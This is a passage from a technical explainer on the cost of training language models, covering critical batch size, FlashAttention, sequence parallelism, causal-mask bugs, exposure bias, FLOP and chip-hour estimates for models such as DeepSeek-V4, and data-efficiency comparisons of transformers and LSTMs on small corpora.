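| Attention, 12 heads | 2.9 hours | 17.9 |
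| LSTM, 12 heads, weights kept on the chip | 5.9 hours | 22.2 |
| LSTM, 1 head, weights kept on the chip | 9.9 hours | 22.1 |
| LSTM, 1 head, NVIDIA's library | 4.5 hours | 25.8 |

The objection is partly right. A well-written LSTM took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long to train as attention, a far smaller gap than the number of sequential steps suggests. (For equal heads, the slowdown is about 25 per cent in the paper's text but roughly twofold in its training times.) The LSTMs also predicted worse on the same number of tokens. But this was a small model on eight GPUs, and batching becomes harder with longer sequences or more chips.

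Memory limits how many tokens a chip can process in one training pass. In both transformers and recurrent networks, the chip has to store some intermediate results from the forward pass for every token, because the backward pass needs them. If a chip has room for the results from 65,536 tokens, it can process 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens, but only one of 65,536. With that one long sequence, a recurrent layer can work on only one token at each step, while an attention layer can work on all 65,536 at once. A program can save memory by discarding some results and recomputing them later, but this requires extra arithmetic.

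### Critical batch size

More chips provide more memory. Data parallelism splits each batch, the set of sequences used for one weight update, among the chips. Each chip computes a gradient from its share, and the chips then average their gradients. The updates must run one after another because each starts from the weights that the last one produced. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, so training can take fewer updates, but only up to a point.

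*Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018) found the same pattern in six kinds of network, including a transformer and an LSTM. At first, doubling the batch size halves the number of updates needed to reach a given error. Then each doubling saves less, until it saves nothing. The halving stopped at batch sizes from 16 to 8,192 examples, depending on the task and the network. When trained on the same sentences, the transformer made better use of large batches than the LSTM, which weakens the case for training recurrent networks on many sequences at once.

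Larger batches reduce the number of updates training needs, but the savings diminish beyond the critical batch size. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, define this as the batch size at which training needs 20 per cent more updates than perfect scaling would predict. They trained transformers with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and found that the critical batch size depends mostly on how much data the model trains on. By their fitted curves, making a model ten times as large raises its critical batch size by only about 22 per cent if the data stay the same, but about triples it if the data grow in proportion.

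*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) turns these findings into a rule for $D$ training tokens:

$$B^* = 22.91\,D^{0.47}$$

For the largest run planned with this rule, which had 152 billion tokens, the formula gives a batch size of about 4.1 million tokens. The researchers stayed 20 per cent below the calculated size for safety.

The critical batch size also changes during training. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, continued training two OLMo language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, from copies saved at different points in their original training. They trained each copy for 2 billion tokens with several batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. For both models, this critical size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at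 about 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens. They then trained a 1-billion-weight model, doubling the batch size twice during the run. It reached a slightly lower loss than the original run with 43 per cent fewer updates. The method assumes that a batch size that does not noticeably raise the loss over 2 billion tokens would not raise it over the rest of training.

This limit matters more for recurrent networks. A recurrent network needs about 300 sequences to keep an H100 busy, which is 1.2 million tokens if each sequence has 4,096. A batch of 16.8 million tokens would therefore fill about 14 H100s. A transformer can get the 300 tokens it needs from one sequence, so it could spread the same batch over as many as 4,096 GPUs, with one sequence on each. With sequences of 131,072 tokens, a recurrent network would need 39 million tokens to fill a single GPU, more than the whole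 batch. These figures are rough because Merrill and colleagues measured transformers, and because programs such as FlashRNN that keep the weights on the chip need fewer sequences.

Batches have grown since then. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model trained on 33 trillion tokens, and its batch grew to 94.4 million tokens during training. The rule above would give about 52 million, but that means applying it to 200 times more data than the runs it was used for, and DeepSeek trained most weights with a different optimiser, Muon. Sequences also grew, from 4,000 tokens to one million, and at that final length a batch of 94.4 million tokens holds fewer than a hundred sequences.

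### Scores that do not fit in memory

Attention can run out of memory on long sequences. A program that follows the formula literally computes and stores the whole $n\times n$ matrix of scores for each head. For 131,072 tokens that is about 17.2 billion scores, or 34 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, and a layer with 64 heads would need 2.2 terabytes. Storing only the unmasked half would still take 1.1 terabytes, far more than the 180 gigabytes on the GPU that Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues used to test *FlashAttention-4* (2026).

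Moving the scores would also take longer than computing them. The program would write them to main memory, read them back for the softmax, write the resulting weights, and read those back to average the values. These four transfers would move about 8.8 terabytes, which takes 0.46 seconds at the Rubin GPU's memory bandwidth. With 128 components per head, the matrix multiplications would take about 0.14 seconds at full speed.

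FlashAttention, first published in 2022, avoids both problems by never storing the full matrix. It divides the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in the fast memory next to the processing elements, then computes the scores one tile at a time, where a tile holds the scores of one block of queries against one block of keys.

The softmax seems to stand in the way, because each weight depends on the total over all keys. A program also normally subtracts the largest score in a row before taking exponentials, so that they do not overflow, and it does not know the largest score until it has seen them all. FlashAttention keeps running values instead. For one query, let $S_j$ be the scores against key block $j$ and $V_j$ the values in that block. The program keeps a running maximum $a_j$, a running sum of exponentials $z_j$ and an unfinished output $o_j$:

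$$a_j=\max(a_{j-1},\,\max S_j)$$
$$z_j=e^{a_{j-1}-a_j}z_{j-1}+\textstyle\sum e^{S_j-a_j}$$
$$o_j=e^{a_{j-1}-a_j}o_{j-1}+e^{S_j-a_j}V_j$$

For each block of queries, the program goes through these steps:

1. It loads the queries and sets the running sum and output to zero and the maximum to minus infinity.
2. It loads a block of keys and values and computes the scores for that tile.
3. It updates the maximum. If the maximum has risen, it scales down the old sum and output to match.
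4. It adds the new exponentials to the sum and the new weighted values to the output, then discards the scores.
5. After the last block of keys, it divides the output by the sum and writes the result to main memory.

Suppose one query has scores of 1, 0, 3 and 2, the four values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40, and each block holds two keys.

| Block | Scores | Running maximum | Running sum | Unfinished output |
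|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1.368 | 17.36 |
| 2 | 3, 2 | 3 | 1.553 | 47.06 |

At the second block the maximum rises from 1 to 3, so the program multiplies the old sum and output by $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, before it adds the new terms. The final output is $47.06/1.553\approx30.3$, the same as an ordinary softmax over all four scores gives. FlashAttention therefore computes exact attention, although rounding can differ slightly. It also skips tiles that the causal mask covers completely, which saves nearly half the work on a long sequence.

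The backward pass needs the attention weights, so FlashAttention recomputes them tile by tile from the queries, the keys and one saved number per query that combines the maximum and the sum. For the layer with 64 heads, those numbers take up about 34 megabytes at 32 bits each. Recomputing the weights adds arithmetic. Zadouri and colleagues count five matrix multiplications per tile in the backward pass, including the repeated one, compared with two in the forward pass. The extra arithmetic is worthwhile because memory was the bottleneck. According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), the original version ran two to three times as fast as standard attention code.

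### FlashAttention on current chips

Each new generation of GPU moves the bottleneck. NVIDIA's B200 multiplies matrices about twice as fast as the H100 but computes exponentials no faster. Each of its processor groups can do 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials. Zadouri and colleagues calculate that, for a typical tile, the exponentials and the matrix multiplications each take 2,048 cycles.

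FlashAttention-4 therefore works on two tiles at once, multiplying matrices for one while computing the softmax for the other. It also approximates 10 to 25 per cent of the exponentials with a polynomial, which runs on other parts of the chip and introduces less error than rounding to the 16-bit format. It rescales the old output only when the maximum has risen enough to change the exponentials by a factor of 256, and corrects for the difference at the end.

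On a B200 it reached 1,613 trillion FLOPs per second, 71 per cent of the chip's maximum. That was up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of NVIDIA's cuDNN library, though later versions adopted many of the same techniques and perform similarly.

*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, September 2026) goes further by using a softmax constant that need not be the row maximum. This works because subtracting any constant from all the scores in a row leaves the softmax unchanged. For attention without a mask, its program fixes the constant in advance and never rescales. With a causal mask, it uses the maximum of the first block and recomputes a tile if the numbers go out of range. Across 24 test cases on a B200, it was 7.3 per cent faster than FlashAttention-4 on average. For causal attention, which language models use,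 the backward pass was 8 per cent faster and the forward pass 1.5 per cent slower. In one profile without a mask, the matrix units were busy for about 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so better scheduling could gain little in that case.

### Splitting one sequence across chips

FlashAttention avoids storing the score matrix, but the chip still has to hold every token's vectors in every layer, and the number of scores to compute still grows with the square of the length. For very long sequences, several chips share the work.

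In ring attention, each chip takes one stretch of the sequence. With 131,072 tokens on eight chips, each holds the queries, keys and values of 16,384 tokens. Every chip first computes attention between its own queries and keys. It then passes its keys and values to the next chip in the ring and receives another set from the chip behind it. After seven exchanges, every chip has had access to all the keys and values for its queries. The running softmax combines the partial results, as it does for tiles on one chip. The chips send keys and values rather than queries because, as *Unleashing Scalable Context Parallelism for Foundation Models Pre-Training via FCP* (2026) explains, grouped-query attention makes the keys and values smaller. A chip can receive the next set while it computes with the current one. The survey *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025) credits *Ring Attention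 with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (2023) with improving this overlap.

The causal mask gives the chips unequal amounts of work. The chip with the first stretch of the sequence needs only its own keys, while the chip with the last stretch needs all eight sets. A common remedy is to give each chip one early piece and one late piece. Large rings also cause delays, because no chip can finish until the keys and values have gone all the way round.

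DeepSpeed-Ulysses divides the work by heads instead. Before the attention calculation, the chips exchange data so that each has the whole sequence for a few of the heads. Each chip then computes its heads without further communication, and a second exchange restores the original division. *Scaling Context, Not Parameters* (2025) uses the ring for a 7-billion-weight model because the number of key and value heads limits how many chips Ulysses can use. *Ring-Zero* (2026) uses Ulysses to train the full-attention layers of a trillion-weight model because of the delays in a large ring.

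A model can also use both ring attention and Ulysses. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, split eight ways. Layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens use a ring, since they need few keys from other chips, and layers that attend to everything use Ulysses. DeepSeek-V4 compresses groups of neighbouring keys and values, so a group can span two chips. Each chip therefore sends its last few uncompressed entries to the next chip before all the chips share their compressed entries.

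### Signs of a leaking mask

Parallel training works only if the mask hides every later token. If a bug shifts the mask by one position, position 2 can attend to "keys", the token it has to predict, and the model learns to copy it. The loss then drops close to zero, which is implausible for real text because several words could usually come next. During generation the next token does not exist yet, so the model has nothing to copy and writes badly. Forgetting to shift the targets has a similar effect, because the model learns to repeat its input.

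Smaller leaks are harder to notice. If a normalisation step averages over the whole sequence, for example, only a little information about later tokens gets through, and the loss may be low but still plausible. A simple test is to change the last token of a sequence and check that the outputs at all earlier positions stay the same apart from rounding. Another is to compute the probabilities of a text in a single pass, then again by feeding the model one more token each time, and check that the two sets match.

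### Exposure bias

Even with a correct mask, training differs from generation. With teacher forcing, the model learns only to continue real text, but during generation it has to continue text that it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. One odd token can lead to a context unlike anything in the training data, where another odd token becomes more likely. Exposure bias also affects recurrent networks trained with teacher forcing, and the training loss does not reveal it because that loss is computed on real text.

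If each token had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and the model could never recover, only 37 per cent of 100-token outputs would be free of errors, and almost no 1,000-token outputs would be. Current models do better than this because many odd tokens do no harm and the model can often correct or work around a mistake.

One early remedy, scheduled sampling, replaced some of the true tokens in training with the model's own predictions. For a transformer, this gives up part of the advantage of parallel training, because the model has to produce those predictions first. Developers now usually train on real text first and on the model's own outputs later. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two such stages. Separate models for fields such as mathematics and coding first learn by reinforcement learning, writing answers and receiving rewards for good ones. A single model then writes its own answers and learns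 to match the probabilities these specialists assign to the tokens. Models write answers one token at a time, but they can score all the tokens of a finished answer in one pass.

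## Estimating the compute for a training run

A developer can estimate the arithmetic in a training run before the run starts. For models trained on short sequences, the estimate needs only the number of weights, $N$, and the number of training tokens, $D$. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a formula that later work adopted as the standard one:

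$$C\approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the total number of FLOPs. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) still uses it in this form.

### Where the six comes from

In the forward pass, the matrix multiplications take one multiplication and one addition per weight for every token, or $2N$ FLOPs.

The backward pass costs twice as much. Suppose a layer computes $y=xW$, and the layers above have already supplied $g_y$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. The program then needs two products:

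$$g_x=g_yW^{\top},\qquad g_W=x^{\top}g_y$$

The layer below needs $g_x$ to continue the backward pass, and the optimiser needs $g_W$ to update the weights. Computing each gradient takes as much arithmetic as the forward product, so the backward pass adds $4N$ operations per token, for a total of $6N$.

Consider a transformer with 80 layers and vectors of $d=8{,}192$ components. Each layer has four $d\times d$ matrices for attention and two feed-forward matrices of $4d^2$ weights each, so

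$$N\approx 12\times\text{layers}\times d^2$$

which gives 64.4 billion weights. Training takes about 387 billion FLOPs per token, and a run of one trillion tokens takes about $3.9\times10^{23}$.

The formula leaves out normalisation, softmax and the weight updates, which add little. It also excludes repeated work. If a program recomputes the entire forward pass to save memory, the chip performs about $8ND$ operations, although training requires only $6ND$. Units can cause a larger error, because some papers count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, which halves every figure. The research institute Epoch AI, whose database underlies Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, counts the pair as two FLOPs.

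Researchers also disagree about which weights to count in $N$. Looking up an embedding takes no multiplication, but the final matrix that scores the vocabulary takes as much compute per weight as any other. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embeddings, and the losses of models with different depths then followed a single trend. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the 2022 Chinchilla study counted all the weights. For the 80-layer model, an embedding table of 50,257 tokens adds only 0.6 per cent to the count. For a model with two layers and vectors of 128 components, among the smallest that Kaplan and colleagues trained, the table holds 16 times as many weights as the rest of the model.

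### The attention term

$N$ includes the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, but comparing tokens with each other takes further arithmetic that involves no weights. For each visible token, a layer spends $2d$ FLOPs on the dot products of all its heads and another $2d$ on adding up the weighted values. Under a causal mask a token sees about $n/2$ positions on average, so the forward pass costs $2nd$ per token in each layer. The backward pass again doubles that, which brings the total to

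$$C_{\text{attention}}\approx 6\times\text{layers}\times n\times d\quad\text{per token}$$

Dividing this by $6N$, with $N=12\times\text{layers}\times d^2$, leaves a simple ratio:

$$\frac{C_{\text{attention}}}{6N}\approx\frac{n}{12d}$$

Kaplan and colleagues dropped the term because they mostly trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, with vectors much wider than $n/12$, which is about 85 components at that length. At current context lengths, ignoring the term is a common and sometimes very large error. The table shows the ratio for $d=8{,}192$ and the multiply-adds per token for one attention layer and one LSTM layer.

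| Context length | Attention term relative to $6N$ | Causal attention layer | LSTM layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.08 | 336 million | 537 million |
| 32,768 | 0.33 | 537 million | 537 million |
| 131,072 | 1.33 | 1.3 billion | 537 million |
| 1,000,000 | 10.2 | 8.5 billion | 537 million |

At a context length of 8,192 tokens, the total compute is about 8 per cent higher than $6ND$. At 131,072 tokens, $6ND$ leaves out more than half of the total, and at a million tokens it leaves out about nine-tenths. These figures assume full attention in every layer, which many long-context models avoid.

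The break-even point of $n=2d$ between attention and an LSTM applies when the attention layer compares every pair of tokens. The causal mask halves the number of comparisons, so the layer needs $4d^2+nd$ multiply-adds per token on average, against the LSTM's $8d^2$, and the two are equal at $n=4d$. Attention therefore takes less compute for texts shorter than 32,768 tokens, about the length of a short book, when vectors have 8,192 components, but only for texts shorter than 4,096 tokens when they have 1,024.

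The shape of the model also affects the compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 layers and vectors of 4,288 components came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 layers and vectors of 1,600. The two have similar numbers of weights, but the deeper model needs three times as much arithmetic for attention at any given context length. The comparison used short contexts, so it doesn't show whether the shallow model would do as well on long ones.

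The omission also distorts comparisons between architectures, because $6ND$ gives the same compute for a transformer and a recurrent model of equal size. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a more exact count to compare transformers with xLSTM, a recurrent design that can train in parallel. The comparison covers several fixed compute budgets and context lengths of 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. For the same budget, longer contexts left the transformers with fewer training tokens, while the xLSTM models kept about the same number. The transformer size that gave the lowest loss for a given budget also shrank. By the ratio above, at 16,384 tokens a transformer with vectors of 1,024 components uses 1.3 times $6N$ on attention, and one with vectors of 4,096 uses a third of $6N$.

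### Why image generators compress their input

Images can produce very long sequences. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel becomes a sequence of 196,608 tokens if the model treats each value as a token. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues planned to study attention limited to a neighbourhood for images, audio and video.

Most autoregressive image generators now shorten the sequence instead. A separate encoder network converts each small area of the picture into a vector, and the number of the nearest entry in a learned list becomes the token for that area. The generator learns to predict these tokens, and a decoder network turns them back into pixels. OpenAI's DALL·E (2021) represented a 256 by 256 picture as a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, each chosen from 8,192 entries.

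The saving is easy to calculate for a transformer with 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 components and about 302 million weights:

| Representation of the picture | Tokens | Attention term relative to $6N$ | Training FLOPs per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every colour value | 196,608 | 16 | $6.1\times10^{15}$ |
| Grid of 32 by 32 | 1,024 | 0.08 | $2.0\times10^{12}$ |
| Grid of 16 by 16 | 256 | 0.02 | $4.7\times10^{11}$ |

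The 32 by 32 grid reduces the compute by a factor of about 3,000. Having fewer tokens accounts for a factor of 192, and the smaller attention term accounts for the remaining factor of 16. Generation also takes 1,024 steps per picture instead of 196,608.

Compression discards information, since the raw picture takes up about 1.6 million bits at 8 bits per value and 1,024 tokens chosen from a list of 8,192 take up only 13,312. Much of the lost detail is fine texture that viewers hardly notice, and a model of raw values would use most of its arithmetic to predict numbers close to their neighbours. But small lettering and distant faces can degrade, and the generator cannot restore detail that its tokens cannot represent. Higher resolution also makes the sequence long again. With one token for every 8 by 8 pixels, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels needs 16,384 tokens, and the attention term in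 the example rises to 1.3 times $6N$.

### Counting a mixture-of-experts model

In the formula so far, every token uses every weight. This isn't true of mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only a few of the experts in a feed-forward layer. Usually a small network scores the experts for each token and picks the highest-scoring ones, although *DeepSeek-V4* describes a fixed rule based on the token's identity for the first few layers. An expert that doesn't process a token does no arithmetic for it in the forward or backward pass. Different tokens in a batch reach different experts, so all the experts can learn.

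The right value for $N$ is therefore the number of active weights, those that one token uses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

$$C\approx 6\times(49\times10^{9})\times(33\times10^{12})\approx 9.7\times10^{24}$$

Using all 1.6 trillion weights would give $3.2\times10^{26}$ FLOPs, which is about 33 times too high. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion weights, 13 billion of them active. It was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of about $2.5\times10^{24}$ FLOPs.

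These estimates count only the compute used by the weights during pretraining, so they omit the attention term and later stages such as reinforcement learning. The ratio $n/(12d)$ would overstate the attention term for DeepSeek-V4, whose layers compress the keys and values and, in some cases, select only part of them. The sequences also grew during training, so an exact total would require the number of tokens at each length.

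Inactive weights still take up memory and add delays that FLOP counts don't include. At two bytes each, 1.6 trillion weights take up 3.2 terabytes, more than one GPU can hold, so the chips have to send each token to wherever its experts are stored. DeepSeek wrote a GPU program that overlaps this communication with the arithmetic.

By the published figures, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 400,000 times as much compute as training the big Transformer translation model of 2017. But the 2017 figure, $2.3\times10^{19}$ FLOPs, is chip time multiplied by chip speed. If the 2017 model's operations are counted the same way as DeepSeek's, the ratio is about a million.

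### From FLOPs to chip-hours

The gap between those two ratios comes from utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum speed that goes into the model's necessary arithmetic. For a chip with a maximum of $P$ FLOPs per second and a utilisation of $u$,

$$\text{chip-hours}=\frac{C}{3600\,u\,P}$$

The timings that Vaswani and colleagues published give $u$ for their run. Each update of the big model took 1.0 seconds and used about 25,000 tokens in each language. The encoder's weights process the source tokens and the decoder's weights process the target tokens, so the 213 million weights needed about $6\times213\text{ million}\times25{,}000$, or $3.2\times10^{13}$, FLOPs per update. Eight P100 GPUs at the assumed 9.5 trillion FLOPs per second could have done $7.6\times10^{13}$ in that second. Utilisation $u$ was therefore about 42 per cent, and the whole run needed about $9.6\times10^{18}$ FLOPs.

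Small models can use a much smaller share of a chip's maximum speed. In the FlashRNN comparison, eight H100s took 2.9 hours to train a transformer with 162 million weights on 15 billion tokens. That is about 175 trillion FLOPs per second on each chip, or roughly 18 per cent of its maximum in a 16-bit format. The 71 per cent that FlashAttention-4 achieved on a B200 applies to a single operation, so the two figures are not comparable. A full training run also spends time on communication, on steps limited by memory bandwidth and on waiting for the slowest chip.

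The assumed utilisation has a large effect on a plan. Suppose a developer trained a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 10,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, at 4 quadrillion FLOPs per second each:

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | Days on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0.67 million | 2.8 |
| 42 per cent | 1.6 million | 6.7 |
| 18 per cent | 3.7 million | 16 |

A developer who schedules a run using the chip's advertised speed would run out of time less than halfway through, even at the better of the two measured rates. Number format also affects speed, as many chips run faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for this, so two runs with equal FLOP counts can take quite different amounts of chip time.

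The same uncertainty affects outsiders who estimate a run's compute from its hardware. *Notable AI models* gives the example of a developer that discloses a run on 30,000 H100s for 45 days. At full speed those chips would perform about $1.2\times10^{26}$ FLOPs, but they would perform $4.8\times10^{25}$ at 42 per cent of that speed and $2.1\times10^{25}$ at 18 per cent. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations from the model's size and data when it knows them.

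### The largest training runs

For the largest models, developers often publish neither the size nor the data. The figures for OpenAI's models in Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, show how far compute has grown:

| Model | Year | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | $1.8\times10^{19}$ |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | $5\times10^{21}$ |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | $2.6\times10^{24}$ |
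| GPT-4 | 2023 | $2.1\times10^{25}$ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly $10^{27}$ |

In December 2026, Our World in Data put the training compute of GPT-6 Astra at about $9.4\times10^{26}$ FLOPs, the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database and nearly 100 times the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The training compute of notable models of all kinds has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. For frontier language models, Epoch AI estimates roughly fivefold growth a year since 2020. Epoch AI also lists a data centre in New Carlisle, used by Amazon and Anthropic, with computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s. At 42 per cent utilisation, the site could complete $9.4\times10^{26}$ FLOPs in about 37 days.

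Estimates for closed models are rough. Epoch AI gives its most reliable estimates a margin of a factor of three in either direction, which would put GPT-6 Astra between $3\times10^{26}$ and $2.8\times10^{27}$ FLOP. The margin is a factor of 10 for less reliable estimates and 31 for speculative ones, some of which come from comparing a model's benchmark scores with other models' scores. About half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

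Benchmark scores can be a misleading guide to training compute when one developer trains more efficiently than another. Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 study with Kaplan and later co-founded Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than $10^{26}$ FLOPs, some considerably less. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the FLOPs figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. Replying there, Vladimir Nesov recalled an earlier guess of $3\times10^{26}$ for the initial training of the Opus 4 models, and now considers it likely that several of them stayed below $10^{26}$.

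## Deciding how much training data is needed

By the formula $C\approx6ND$, a developer can use the same compute to train a large model on less text or a small model on more. Two claims about data affect this choice and are easy to confuse. The first is that attention needs more data than recurrence because it builds in fewer assumptions about order and distance. The evidence for this is mixed and comes mostly from small experiments. The second claim, that large models need more data whatever layers they use, has much stronger support, and developers plan large training runs around it.

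### What a layer assumes before training

A recurrent layer has order and recency built in, because older tokens reach it only through the latest state. Researchers call such a built-in assumption an inductive bias. An attention layer has to learn from data that neighbouring words often matter most, except where the mask or position encoding already supplies that information. An assumption that fits the data leaves less to learn, so training needs fewer examples, but one that doesn't fit limits what the layer can learn.

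In the best-known experiment on this question, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, 2020) compared attention with convolution. They cut pictures into small patches and trained a transformer to classify each picture from its sequence of patches. Convolutional networks assume that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The transformer's position vectors initially held no information about which patches were neighbours.

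When trained on 1.3 million images without strong regularisation, the transformer scored a few percentage points below ResNets, a standard convolutional design, of similar size. With about 300 million images, it scored higher. The largest transformer reached 88.55 per cent accuracy on the ImageNet test, against 87.54 for a large ResNet trained on the same images, and took about a quarter of the chip time to train.

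*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) reports that convolutional networks trained on a dataset of about four billion images matched the published results of vision transformers at comparable compute budgets. Many researchers had concluded that convolution could not compete on very large datasets. The results suggest that convolution's built-in assumptions, which helped when image data were scarce, did no visible harm when data were plentiful.

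### Transformers and recurrent networks on small corpora

For text, much of the evidence comes from BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023. Entrants train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, amounts that a child might hear. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the 2026 edition, which keeps these limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

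In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, one of the more careful comparisons at this scale, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tuned transformers and LSTMs separately for each amount of text and trained each model three times. The test consists of sentence pairs such as "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" and "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?". A model is correct when it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The table gives the average accuracy over four grammatical constructions.

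| Training words | Child-oriented text: transformer | Child-oriented text: LSTM | Wikipedia: transformer | Wikipedia: LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60.3 | 64.1 | 50.1 | 46.7 |
| 30 million | 62.8 | 64.9 | 62.7 | 55.3 |
| 50 million | 66.9 | 64.5 | 61.9 | 59.7 |
| 100 million | 74.7 | 71.5 | 66.1 | 62.2 |

On child-oriented text, the LSTM leads up to 30 million words and the transformer leads from 50 million, as the first claim predicts, but on Wikipedia text the transformer leads throughout. The pattern is also fragile. When Yang and colleagues removed sentences that directly illustrate the tested rules, the transformer led 63.6 to 60.8 at 10 million words. On one construction, the same transformer's accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 points across runs, so a four-point gap in the average means little.

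Newer recurrent designs do somewhat better than the LSTM. Haller, Golde and Akbik (2024), in *BabyHGRN*, trained five models with 300 to 360 million weights on 10 million words and averaged their scores on three tests. The LSTM scored 54.8 and the transformer 56.0, while the newer recurrent designs scored 56.7 (Mamba), 57.0 (xLSTM) and 57.5 (HGRN2). On the test of basic world knowledge, all five were close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so the differences come almost entirely from grammar.

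A year later, *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (Haller, Golde and Akbik, 2025) replaced the self-attention in a transformer with the recurrent layer mLSTM. With 10 million words of training data, the recurrent model's average score was 36.0 and the transformer's was 32.3. The whole gap comes from one task, keeping track of which objects are in which boxes, on which the recurrent model scored 40.9 and the transformer 18.1. Guessing among the five possible answers would give 20. With 100 million words, the recurrent model led by 0.4 points, well within the variation between repeated runs.

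In *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), the comparison between transformers and LSTMs also depended on the measure. Transformers predicted held-out text better on every training corpus, but LSTMs assigned higher probabilities to the sentences of BLiMP, a widely used grammar test. In *Efficient Language Modeling for Low-Resource Settings with Hybrid RNN-Transformer Architectures*, Lindenmaier, Papay and Padó (2025) replaced only some attention layers with feed-forward and recurrent ones. Their models beat existing models of similar size on two small text collections.

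The advantage of recurrence is clearest on artificial tasks that suit it. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured how many examples a network needs to learn parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones. A recurrent network can solve this by flipping one bit of its state each time it reads a one. For strings of up to ten digits, the LSTM needed 21 examples and the transformer 549. When the networks also learned to write out the running answers after the string, the transformer needed only 198 examples and the LSTM 692.

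A more direct test is to add an assumption to a transformer and leave the rest unchanged. Yang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the attention scores, larger for more distant words, and gradually removed it during training, so the model began with a preference for recent words. They also tried training first on artificial nested brackets, and using each sentence's grammatical structure to guide attention. These changes improved general grammar scores after training on 10 million words but did not consistently help with the four constructions. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that a built-in fading memory helped transformers learn language.

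The training objective can matter more than the choice between attention and recurrence. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, list these average scores on language tasks for models limited to 100 million words:

| Model | Sequence layer | Training objective | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, best version | attention | mostly filling in hidden words, some next-token prediction | 63.0 |
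| Simple Diffusion | attention | filling in hidden words | 58.4 |
| GPT-2 | attention | next-token prediction | 55.4 |
| BLaLM, by Haller and colleagues | mLSTM | next-token prediction | 54.4 |

GPT-BERT also differs from GPT-2 in its layers and settings, so the training objective does not explain the whole 7.6-point gap. Still, the gap between the two models trained only on next-token prediction is one point.

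When text is plentiful, the classic LSTM needs more compute than a transformer to reach the same loss. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers of up to 29 million weights on web text. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a moderate loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A transformer may be less accurate when trained on only a few tens of millions of words, because it has fewer built-in assumptions, but developers of large models use about a million times as much text.

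### The loss formula

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's loss falls smoothly as model size, data and compute grow. They advised using most of any extra compute to train larger models. With ten times the compute, they recommended about 5.5 times as many weights but only 1.8 times as many tokens. The same year, OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two tokens per weight.

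Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, tested this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the loss:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, because real text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having only $N$ weights, and the third is the loss added by training on only $D$ tokens. If the data stay fixed, a larger model reduces only the second term.

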